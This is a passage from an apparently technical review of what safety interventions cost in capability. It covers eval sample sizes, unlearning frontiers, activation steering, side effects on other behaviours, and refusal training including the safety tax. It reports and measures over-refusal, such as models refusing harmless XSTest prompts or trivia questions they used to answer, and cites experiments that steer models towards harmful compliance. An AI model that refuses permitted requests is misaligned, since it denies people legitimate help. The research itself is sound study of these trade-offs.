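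Of the three behaviours that Raj also tested in free text, only sycophancy carried over reliably. These are the average grades, from 0 to 4, that a language model gave the responses:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unmodified | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, and steering against hallucination produced slightly more of it. These averages also leave out some of the worst results, because Raj removed 12 of the 288 comparisons before grading, each with at least one response still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and 7 of them from the 24 prompts on which Raj steered that model away from refusal. Removing them stops runaway responses from distorting the comparison of behaviours, but failing to end a response is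 itself a capability loss, and the multiple-choice tests could not have detected it.

### Why a tight budget needs many questions

The poor survival at 1 point may mean that steering did real damage, or that the tests were too small to rule damage out. Raj mentions the second possibility, and a short calculation shows how serious it is.

Suppose an intervention does no harm on balance but changes whether the model is right on 6 percent of the questions, half of them for the better and half for the worse. Each question then contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the total change. The average is 0 and the variance is the share of flipped answers, 0.06. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for such paired differences as the square root of the variance divided by the number of questions, and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. With 1,500 questions,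 the size of most of Raj's test sets, the half-width is

1.96 × √(0.06 / 1,500) = 0.0124

or about 1.24 points. If the measured change is exactly zero, the lower bound is −1.24, and a budget of 1 point rejects a harmless setting. To bring the half-width down to 1 point, the evaluator needs 0.06 × (1.96 / 0.01)², or about 2,300 questions.

Even 2,300 questions is a minimum. A harmless setting's measured loss varies by chance around zero, and with 2,300 questions the setting passes only when chance is neutral or in its favour, which is about half the time. Passing 80 percent of the time takes about 4,700 questions. Having several protected tests makes passing them all less likely. With 1,500 questions per test and 6 percent flips, a harmless setting passes one test at a 1-point budget about 35 percent of the time, and three independent tests about 4 percent of the time. At a 3-point budget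 it passes all three about 99 percent of the time. Noise alone could therefore produce a jump in survival between 1 and 3 points, and Raj's results don't show how much of the jump came from noise.

The number of answers that flip between right and wrong depends on the test. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and in the typical comparison 14 percent of MMLU answers and 4.5 percent of HellaSwag answers flipped. If steering has similar effects, a confidence interval with a half-width of 1 point would take about 5,400 MMLU questions or 1,700 HellaSwag questions. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so an evaluator can use more of them when needed. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions in its official test set, and Raj used them all. For a setting that flips 6 percent of those answers, the half-width can't go below 1.4 points.

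The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Singh's planning formula aims for an 80 percent chance of success when there is no true difference. For MMLU, it gives 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. These figures assume that the two models' results are paired question by question. Treating their scores as independent samples would raise the 2-point figure to 7,727.

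A compressed model can match the original's accuracy while getting different questions right. This happened in 128 of the 145 comparisons in which Singh found exactly equal accuracy. In the most extreme case, 17 percent of the answers in one MMLU subject went from right to wrong and another 17 percent from wrong to right. Reporting the share of flipped answers next to the net change takes no extra work and lets the reader judge how precise the net change can be.

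These calculations can be too optimistic for two reasons. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage or one question in many languages, and a model that fails one tends to fail the rest. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Written answers also vary between attempts, so some switch between right and wrong even if the model is unchanged. Miller advises asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In a worked example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

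### Summing up a frontier in one number

Shkabrii and colleagues compare seven methods on eight benchmarks, which produces dozens of curves, so they summarise each curve by the area under it. The horizontal axis shows forgetting, rescaled so that 0 is the original model and 1 is the target, which is either a model retrained without the forget set or chance accuracy. The vertical axis shows utility, the fraction of the original model's performance that remains. On MMLU, they count only accuracy above chance. They cap both measures at 1.

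When the target is chance accuracy, forgetting is 1 minus the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps. The model in the earlier example kept 20 percent, so forgetting is 0.8. If MMLU accuracy falls from 58 to 55 percent, utility is (55 − 25) / (58 − 25) = 0.91.

For every level of forgetting from 0 to 1, the evaluator then takes the best utility that the method reaches at that level or higher. For example, a method's frontier might consist of the points (0.4, 0.98), (0.7, 0.95) and (0.9, 0.80), where the first number is forgetting and the second is utility.

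| Level of forgetting required | Best utility available | Contribution to the area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.392 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.160 |
| 0.9 to 1 | none | 0 |

The area is 0.837. A method that reached the target without loss would score 1, and one that caused no forgetting would score 0. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from the unmodified model, would give 0.86, so a report should state how the area was calculated.

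A second method with a single point at (0.93, 0.90) has the same area, since 0.93 × 0.90 is also 0.837, but which method is better depends on what the developer needs. If the developer needs forgetting of at least 0.9, the second method is better because it keeps 90 percent of the model's utility, compared with 80 percent for the first. A developer who can't accept a utility loss of more than 5 percent can still reach forgetting of 0.7 with the first method, but has no acceptable setting with the second. The area gives equal weight to every level of forgetting, including mild levels that would be useless for removing hazardous knowledge. An evaluator who has a loss budget should report the effect at that budget, with the area as a supplement.

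Averaging and rescaling remove further detail. Shkabrii and colleagues report a mean area of 0.95 for their own method and at most 0.90 for the others, but their summary chart rescales each benchmark so that the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A difference of 0.02 between the best and worst methods on one benchmark can therefore look as large as a difference of 0.5 on another.

### False frontiers from unequal tuning

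The area also depends on how many settings the evaluator tried. Without the middle point, the first method's area would fall to 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.792, even though the method itself would be the same. Adding a setting can raise the area but never lower it, so the comparison favours whichever method was tuned more.

Giving every method the same settings doesn't solve this. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL Min, which makes the forget set less probable while penalising changes in output on the retain set. They scored each method by its accuracy on retained subjects minus its accuracy on forgotten ones, using new examples. RMU won clearly at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. A paper that used one rate for both methods could therefore have ranked either one first. Five of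 the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed used one configuration for all methods.

It is better to tune each method separately. *ShadowBench* (2026) tries five learning rates for each method and saves the model after each of up to three passes through the data. A saved model is eligible only if it no longer names the forgotten person or thing when asked directly and has not collapsed. One method needed a higher learning rate than the others before it had any effect on Qwen3-8B, so a shared rate would have misrepresented it. Shkabrii and colleagues argue for comparing whole frontiers partly because the criterion for choosing the saved model can change the ranking of methods, a finding they cite from *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025).

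Their own search covered about 2,400 configurations and took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors, which many evaluators can't afford. Equal effort is also hard to define. Simple gradient ascent has only a learning rate to tune, while a more elaborate method may have four or five settings and therefore many more combinations to try. On one benchmark, Shkabrii and colleagues gave every method exactly nine runs, which is easier to defend but may disadvantage the methods with more settings.

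A method tried at more settings also has more chances to benefit from luck. Suppose that all the settings of a method are equally good and that each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 5 settings will look about 1.2 points better than it is, and the best of 50 about 2.2 points better, so a method with ten times as many settings gains about 1 point from luck alone. The remedy, which Raj used within a single method, is to choose the settings on one set of questions, measure every method's chosen settings again on another set, and draw the published frontier from the second measurements. The report should also state how many settings were tried for each method.

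## Activation steering: what stronger steering costs and why

Several groups have measured how the damage from steering grows with strength, and there are two main explanations for it.

### Building a steering vector

A steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations for opposite examples. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use 256 pairs of texts, one showing a concept such as positive sentiment and the other its opposite. They take the activation at the last token of each text, at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. They then divide the average difference by its norm to get a direction *s* of length 1, and add α*s* to every token's activation at that layer, where α sets the steering strength.

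Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the averages were (4, 1, 3) for the positive texts and (1, 1, −1) for the negative ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), with norm 5, so *s* is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A coefficient of 10 adds (6, 0, 8) to every activation. The second number cancels because its average is the same in both sets. Any average difference between the sets remains in *s*, so the pairs should differ in the target behaviour and as little else as possible.

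The pairs must also produce a difference in the model's activations. Contrasting harmful with harmless requests can give a refusal vector for a model that refuses the harmful ones. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) found that this fails for a model without safety training, because it answers both kinds of request. They instead contrasted refusing and complying responses to harmful requests. Even careful pairs don't always give a working vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* built one vector for each of 67 behaviours, and only 47 to 52, depending on the model, reliably changed the intended behaviour.

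### Linear gain and quadratic loss

A model scores every possible next token, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. At low strengths, steering changes each score roughly in proportion to the strength. Wolf and colleagues use this to explain why the target effect at first grows faster than the capability loss.

On a prompt that tests the target behaviour, the vector raises the scores of wanted answers relative to unwanted ones. Let *B* be the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one, *B*<sub>0</sub> its value without steering, and *r* the strength. Then

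*B*(*r*) ≥ tanh(*kr* + artanh *B*<sub>0</sub>)

where *k* depends on how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. This curve is close to a straight line in the middle and flattens as *B* approaches 1, when nearly all answers are already the wanted ones.

On an unrelated question, say in medical genetics, the vector has no reason to favour the right answer or any wrong one. Relative to the right answer, it raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others. These changes don't cancel out, because probabilities depend on exponentials. If one wrong answer's score rises by 0.1 and an equally likely one's falls by 0.1, their weights are multiplied by 1.105 and 0.905, and their total weight grows by 0.5 percent. With changes of 0.2, the total grows by 2 percent, so doubling the strength quadruples the damage. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of the right answer without steering,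 the bound on its probability with steering is

*P*(*r*) ≤ *P*<sub>0</sub> / (*P*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>) *a* (1 + *c*²*r*²/2))

where *c* measures how much noise the vector adds to the scores, and *a*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how tight the bound is.

The table below treats both bounds as exact. Its values are invented but plausible: *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.5, *a* = 1, and a model that, before steering, gives the wanted answer 25 percent of the time and assigns 80 percent probability to the right answer to an unrelated question.

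| Strength | Rise in wanted answers | Drop in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 46 points | 7.3 points |
| 4 | 70 points | 22.9 points |

Halving the steering strength from 2 to 1 keeps half of the gain in the target effect but only about a quarter of the capability loss. Halving it from 4 to 2 keeps two thirds of the gain, because the gain has started to level off by 4.

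The derivation assumes that the change in the final layer's activations is proportional to the steering strength, that this change separates wanted from unwanted answers, and that its effect on the most likely answers to unrelated questions is random. Wolf and colleagues confirmed the first assumption for small steering strengths.

The second bound is also loose at low strengths. In the experiments, *a* was at most 0.5. With *a* = 0.5 and the other values as above, the bound starts at 89 percent, well above the model's actual 80 percent. It falls below 80 percent only at strengths over 2.8. The mathematics therefore doesn't prove that weak steering does any damage, and the evidence for a quadratic loss at low strengths comes from measurements.

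Wolf and colleagues took these measurements on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the version without safety training away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat version towards them. In all four cases, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to raise the intended answers from a minority to a majority. With the same vectors, the probability of correct answers in three MMLU subjects fell along curves of roughly the predicted shape, and the loss at 2.5 was still modest. Performance on a coding test also peaked near zero strength. The constants matched less well, since fitting the behaviour curves gave values of 0.5 to 3 for *k*, while estimating it from the model's activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. The theory therefore predicts the shape of a frontier better than the strength at which damage becomes serious.

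### Leaving the region the model was trained on

*Why Steering Works* instead attributes the capability loss to activations leaving the region that later layers can process reliably. During training, a model's activations occupy only a small part of the space of possible values, and later layers learn to process activations from that part. A small push along the steering vector changes the behaviour while keeping the activation near this region, but a large push moves it far outside.

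The paper measures two quantities using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing the target concept and one its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, so it falls when the model would rather write something else, such as gibberish. Both depend on a validity factor *D*, which falls as the coefficient *m* pushes the activation out of the usual region. For positive *m*,

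*D*(*m*) = (1 + (*m* − *m*<sub>+</sub>)² / *L*)<sup>−*p*</sup>

preference = (α*m* + β) *D*(*m*) + *b*

utility = β′ *D*(*m*) + *b*′

Here *m*<sub>+</sub> is the steering coefficient at which validity is highest, and *L* and *p* control how fast validity decays. All three have separate values for negative coefficients. In these formulas, α is the slope of the gain, not the steering coefficient.

With *m*<sub>+</sub> = 0, *L* = 4 and *p* = 1, validity is 0.8 at a coefficient of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. If β and *b* are zero, preference is 0.8α, 1.0α and 0.8α at those coefficients. Preference is therefore the same at 4 as at 1, but utility is far lower, which is how a sweep curve can turn back on itself. Close to its peak, *D* falls with the square of the distance from *m*<sub>+</sub>, so this account predicts a roughly linear gain and a quadratic loss at low strengths.

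For steering vectors, tested on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B with three sets of concepts, the curves accounted for 93 to 99 percent of the variation in preference and 97 to 99 percent of the variation in utility. But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants when it covers both directions of steering, and the utility curve has eight. Curves that flexible can fit many smooth shapes, and the formulas use only the coefficient, not a measured distance from the usual region. The fit therefore supports the predicted shape more than the explanation for it. Utility here is also a narrow measure, so a good fit to it doesn't show how much mathematical ability or factual knowledge a model has lost.

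### Side effects on other behaviours

Both accounts assume that the damaged abilities are unrelated to the vector. But if a vector consistently pushes some other behaviour in one direction, Wolf and colleagues' assumption of randomness fails. That side effect can grow in proportion to the steering strength, in which case halving the strength only halves the effect.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* shows how common such effects are. It tested each working steering vector on two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B at five strengths, within the widest range of coefficients that did not produce broken text. The models answered up to 96 prompts, from coding problems to borderline harmful requests, four times each at every strength. Another language model graded every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The study then fitted a straight line to each behaviour's grades against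 steering strength, and the grades departed from it only slightly.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. A typical side effect changed the grade by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. About 64 percent of the variance was accounted for by one pattern, in which many vectors made responses either more elaborate or more terse, and behaviours such as explaining in depth or taking the initiative changed along with the level of elaboration.

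Developers sometimes try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 percent. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. On one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of the pairs where both were significant. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction was no better as a safety check, because it didn't correlate positively with the vector's measured effect on refusal.

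A better forecast used the unsteered model's activations to estimate how steering at one layer would change activations at a later layer, and how that change would affect each behaviour. Among the 10 percent of side effects it predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast is accurate enough to help an evaluator decide which behaviours to test first, but not to replace the tests.

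*SteeringSafety* looked at safety behaviours in particular. It applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with the aim of increasing harmful compliance, reducing hallucination or reducing bias. It then measured changes across 17 datasets. Its entanglement score is the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the target:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

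Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also means that an improvement counts as entanglement.

Reasoning scores barely moved, with entanglement below 2 percent in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and in moral and political judgements. These moved by over 10 percent in Llama and around 5 percent in the other two models. Testing only reasoning would have missed most of this. The effects were also hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

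By default, *SteeringSafety* rejects vectors that change the model's output too much on ordinary instructions, measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, the target effect on harmfulness and hallucination was at least as large, but entanglement often more than doubled. The study compares selected settings rather than a sweep of strengths, so it can't show whether a weaker version of a rejected vector would have been acceptable.

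### Refusal, over-refusal and cleaned vectors

Raj's refusal vectors failed to increase refusal in free text, but others have worked. The program adds the vector to every prompt, so the model may also refuse harmless requests. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) tested a refusal vector on 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. They also tried to remove the vector's effect on harmless requests.

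| Model and vector | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmless requests refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 32.5% | 56.3% | 4.7% |
| With refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% | 11.6% |
| With cleaned vector | 27.5% | 61.3% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 25.3% | 43.7% | 43.4% |
| With refusal vector | 15.3% | 39.0% | 48.1% |
| With cleaned vector | 20.3% | 41.0% | 45.9% |

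On Qwen, the refusal vector lowered harmful compliance by 18 points, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model fully answered by almost as much. The model partially answered some of the affected harmless requests and refused others. A stronger vector should make the model refuse more requests of both kinds, until its output becomes incoherent. These results come from a single strength, so they don't show whether refusals of harmless requests rise more slowly than refusals of harmful ones at low strengths. If they do, a weaker vector would be the better choice.

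Aravindan and colleagues clean a vector by training a new one of the same norm. The goal is for the new vector to produce the same activations at a later layer as the original vector does on harmful requests, and the same activations as the unsteered model on harmless ones.

Cleaning the vector removed much of the safety gain on both models. On Qwen, the model steered with the cleaned vector still answered fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than the unsteered model, a combination the original vector probably could not produce at any strength. On Llama, the cleaned vector kept half of the original vector's 10-point reduction in harmful compliance, and full answers to harmless requests fell by 2.7 points. If the original vector's effects grow in proportion to its strength, using it at half strength would give the same reduction with a loss of 2.4 points. Cleaning may therefore have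 been no better for Llama than reducing the original vector's strength, which could be checked by testing both vectors at a range of strengths.

The same method can also stop a vector meant for another purpose from making the model less safe. Steering Qwen towards corrigibility raised harmful compliance from 28.7 to 45.0 percent. Cleaning the vector brought compliance back to about the unsteered level and kept the gain in corrigibility. Aravindan and colleagues again report one result per vector. Simply subtracting the refusal direction from the vector did not fully restore safety on Qwen, and on Llama it weakened the intended effect. This agrees with the finding that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction is a poor guide to its effect on refusal.

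*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* uses an optimiser to search for a change to the steering vector that restores safety while keeping the steering effect and limiting false refusals. The search finds a single direction whose removal substantially reduces harmful compliance, including under types of attack that the search did not use. This suggests that much of the safety cost of these vectors comes from a part that contributes little to the steering effect.

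### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and norm. Rotation turns the activation towards the vector and keeps the norm fixed. Supporters of rotation reason that concepts depend on direction, and that an unusual norm might harm the model.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested both ideas on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Their results supported the first idea. Simple classifiers detected the concepts about as well with every activation rescaled to the same norm as without rescaling, and did little better than chance when given only the norm.

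To test the second idea, they compared rotation with a version of addition that chooses a separate coefficient for each token, so that both methods reach the same angle. They swept four cosine similarities between activation and vector, from 0.1 to 0.7. The geometry shows what differs. For an activation that starts at right angles to the vector, the two methods have these effects:

| Cosine similarity reached | Norm after addition | Part unrelated to the vector, after rotation |
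|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 105% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 115% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 140% | 71% |

Adding a steering vector makes the activation longer but leaves its components orthogonal to the vector unchanged. Rotating the activation toward the vector keeps its length fixed, so the orthogonal components have to shrink, and these carry all the model's other information about the context.

At high strengths, rotation increased perplexity much more and lost more accuracy on MMLU. It produced the target effect better, with the highest scores at a cosine of only 0.5, so neither method was better on both capability and target effect throughout the sweep. Aparin and Gaintseva then also lengthened the rotated activations by 20 percent. At a cosine of 0.7, this lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the target scores by no more than about 2.5 points. This result counts against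 a simple version of the off-manifold account, in which any departure from the usual norm should do harm. The evidence is limited because each model was steered at only one layer and the MMLU test had only 300 questions.

### Finding the least disruptive step

Many activations have the same norm and the same angle to the steering vector. Rotation picks the one nearest to the original activation. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, present a method called COAST that picks the one expected to disturb other features least. If *h* is the original activation and *x* the new one, both scaled to norm 1, COAST minimises

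(*x* − *h*)<sup>T</sup> Σ (*x* − *h*)

The matrix Σ is the average of *hh*<sup>T</sup> over the activations for ordinary text. It gives changes a larger penalty along directions in which ordinary activations are large. If their mean square is 0.09 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a step of the same size has nine times the penalty along the first. COAST starts from the rotated activation and moves in small steps towards a lower penalty, always keeping the required norm and angle. When the penalty is the same in every direction, COAST gives the same answer as rotation.

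Nguyen and colleagues varied the steering strength on four models and measured the success rate of harmful requests, which was the target effect, and accuracy on six capability tests of 100 questions each. At equal success rates, COAST was up to 20 percent more accurate than plain addition, but most of that advantage seems to come from rotation. Averaged over all strengths, COAST and rotation differed by at most 2.1 points in success rate and 0.4 points in accuracy, and rotation was ahead on some models. These averages could hide a larger difference at useful strengths, but they give little reason to prefer COAST over rotation, which is simpler.

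The finding that rotation beats addition seems to contradict Aparin and Gaintseva. This may be partly because Nguyen and colleagues' version of addition uses the same coefficient for every token, which rotates small activations much further than large ones.

The formula for estimating capability loss may be more useful than the method. On Qwen2.5 14B, its estimates had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of the six tests, across different methods and strengths. An evaluator could therefore use it to narrow down the settings before running full capability tests.

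### Steering only when needed

Most prompts to a chatbot need no correction, and steering them anyway brings damage without any benefit. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to existing steering methods. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability *g* that a token's activation *x* belongs to the unwanted kind of text, and the new activation is

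*x*′ = (1 − *g*) *x* + *g* *T*(*x*)

where *T*(*x*) is the activation after ordinary steering. A token with *g* = 0.05 gets a twentieth of the full push. They trained the gates for toxicity on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

When the overall strength was varied from 0 to 10, gated steering kept more MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity at any given level of toxicity. A second comparison held the methods to a common loss budget, which allowed perplexity to rise by 5 percent and MMLU accuracy to fall by 3 percent relative to the original model. CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer are earlier methods that adapt steering to the input. The table gives the toxicity of the responses.

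| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Plain addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Addition with gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

*SteeringSafety* also tested steering only on certain inputs, at selected settings. For harmful compliance, this kept the full target effect of unfiltered steering and reduced entanglement nearly to the filtered level. It worked poorly against bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the trigger, so steering switched on too often.

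Gating makes the choice of capability tests especially important. Perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on MMLU measure damage on harmless text, where the gate is mostly closed, so they are weak measures of response quality when it opens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given an unrelated fairy tale, the model switched to computer code under plain addition but continued the story under gated addition. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, gated addition kept bananas out of the response but produced a muddle of numbers and file names. Evaluators should therefore also grade fluency and relevance on prompts that open the gate.

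## Refusal training: over-refusal and lost reasoning accuracy

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so any damage it does stays in the model, whereas a steering vector has no effect once it is no longer added to the activations.

### Training by example and by reward

Supervised refusal training makes the refusals in the developer's examples more probable. The loss for each token of a refusal is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so a token with *p* = 0.1 gets nine times the push of a token with *p* = 0.9. Refusals in an unfamiliar style therefore change the weights more than refusals the model was already likely to produce.

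For the reinforcement learning stage, a common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same request several times, a grader gives each response a reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model refuses a harmful request twice and complies twice, with a reward of 1 for each refusal and 0 for each compliant response. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each compliant response has an advantage of −1. Training therefore makes the refusals more likely and the compliant responses less likely. If all four responses are refusals, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

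Intervention strength depends on the number of safety examples, the number of passes through them, the learning rate, and the weight of safety in the reward. The kind of data matters as much as the amount, because safety training that includes only harmful requests doesn't teach the model when to answer.

### Measuring over-refusal

The usual test for over-refusal is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful counterparts. A model that reacts to the words instead of the intent refuses both kinds. Graders sort responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, so researchers should state how they count partial refusals. Graders can also be wrong, and *CourtGuard* (2026) predicts that most disagreements will be over prompts that are safe but sensitive, such as questions about privacy.

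The *XSTest* prompts are short, simple, single-turn and in English. *XSTest* therefore warns that the test can reveal a weakness but can't show that a model is strong in general. Small changes to a prompt sometimes turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

*OR-Bench* (2024) generates its prompts automatically, which allows a much larger test. It counts a refusal as over-refusal when the model could have given a safe and plausible answer. A shop owner's question about popular shoplifting methods is one of its examples of what a model should answer. Borderline cases like this make the score depend on what the evaluator considers safe.

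Two models with the same overall refusal rate can differ in how consistently they refuse. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B on about 10,000 prompts, made by rephrasing 2,000 borderline requests. Each model refused about 4.7 percent. The paper scored consistency by comparing each refused prompt with similar prompts that the model accepted. By this score, 41 percent of Mistral's refusals were inconsistent, but only 0.4 percent of Qwen's were. The score is indirect because it relies on differences in token embeddings and probabilities. A simpler check is to count the requests that a model answers in one phrasing and refuses in another.

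### Over-refusal and capability loss can move in opposite directions

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, fine-tuned three models on safety data designed to avoid unnecessary refusals. They also trained the models to decline questions they couldn't answer, and tried the two stages in both orders. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

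| Training | Harmful AdvBench requests refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 21.4% | 26.4% | 62.9% | 65.5% |
| Safety only | 64.8% | 12.4% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 69.4% | 15.2% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 95.4% | 74.8% | 46.6% | 35.3% |

Safety training alone halved over-refusal but lowered the school mathematics score by 15 points. An evaluator who checked only refusals would have seen an improvement on both kinds of request. The last two rows differ only in the order of the same two datasets, which changed over-refusal by 60 points and the mathematics score by 31. In Qwen2.5 7B, safety training alone also lowered over-refusal, but it raised the GSM8K score.

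Some lost accuracy comes from over-refusal. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, safety training lowered Llama's correct answers from 63.1 to 48.5 percent and raised refusals from 17.2 to 32.3 percent, while wrong answers hardly changed. On balance, the model had started refusing questions it used to answer correctly. Counting refusals separately on capability tests shows whether a model has lost an ability or stopped using it, and these problems need different remedies.

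### The safety tax

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which makes them better at mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of refusal training on models that had already been trained to reason. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen 32B on worked reasoning examples. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, which started from the same Qwen model.

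The researchers compared two safety datasets of 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The other was a sample of harmful questions from SafeChain, an existing dataset with long chains of thought. Each training run made five passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00005. To measure how well the training reduced harmful answers, they asked 1,000 unseen questions from the BeaverTails dataset and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers.

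| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. Reasoning training had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. SafeChain halved that rate but lowered accuracy by 7 points. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model less accurate than before its reasoning training. None of the four rows is both safer and more accurate than another.

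The losses are too large and too consistent to be chance, although AIME alone would be weak evidence because it has only 30 problems, and SafeChain's 10-point loss there amounts to three of them. On GPQA, where guessing scores 25 percent, the model kept 31 percent of its original margin over guessing after DirectRefusal training.

The form of the examples probably explains why direct refusals made the model safer but reduced its reasoning accuracy more. All 1,000 DirectRefusal examples go from a question to a refusal in the same short way. This pattern is easy to learn, but it also trains the model to stop reasoning early, and neither dataset includes ordinary problems that would teach it to keep reasoning on other questions. SafeChain preserves long reasoning, but that reasoning can still end in an answer instead of a refusal. When asked for a Spanish swear word, the model trained on SafeChain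 reasoned at length and offered some.

Huang and colleagues treat the request in that example as harmful, though many people would consider it a language question. They did not measure over-refusal, so some of DirectRefusal's apparent safety may come from refusing harmless requests.

DirectRefusal had the same pattern of effects on the other two models, cutting harmful answers to 6.3 and 1.2 percent and lowering GPQA accuracy by about 15 points in each. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA accuracy by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's reasoning, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. On LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent, so LIMO did better on both measures without it.

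Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, they tested only two datasets at one learning rate, without mixing in ordinary tasks, and report results only from the end of each run. An earlier checkpoint or a smaller learning rate might have given a better trade-off.

### Putting the safety data in the model's own words

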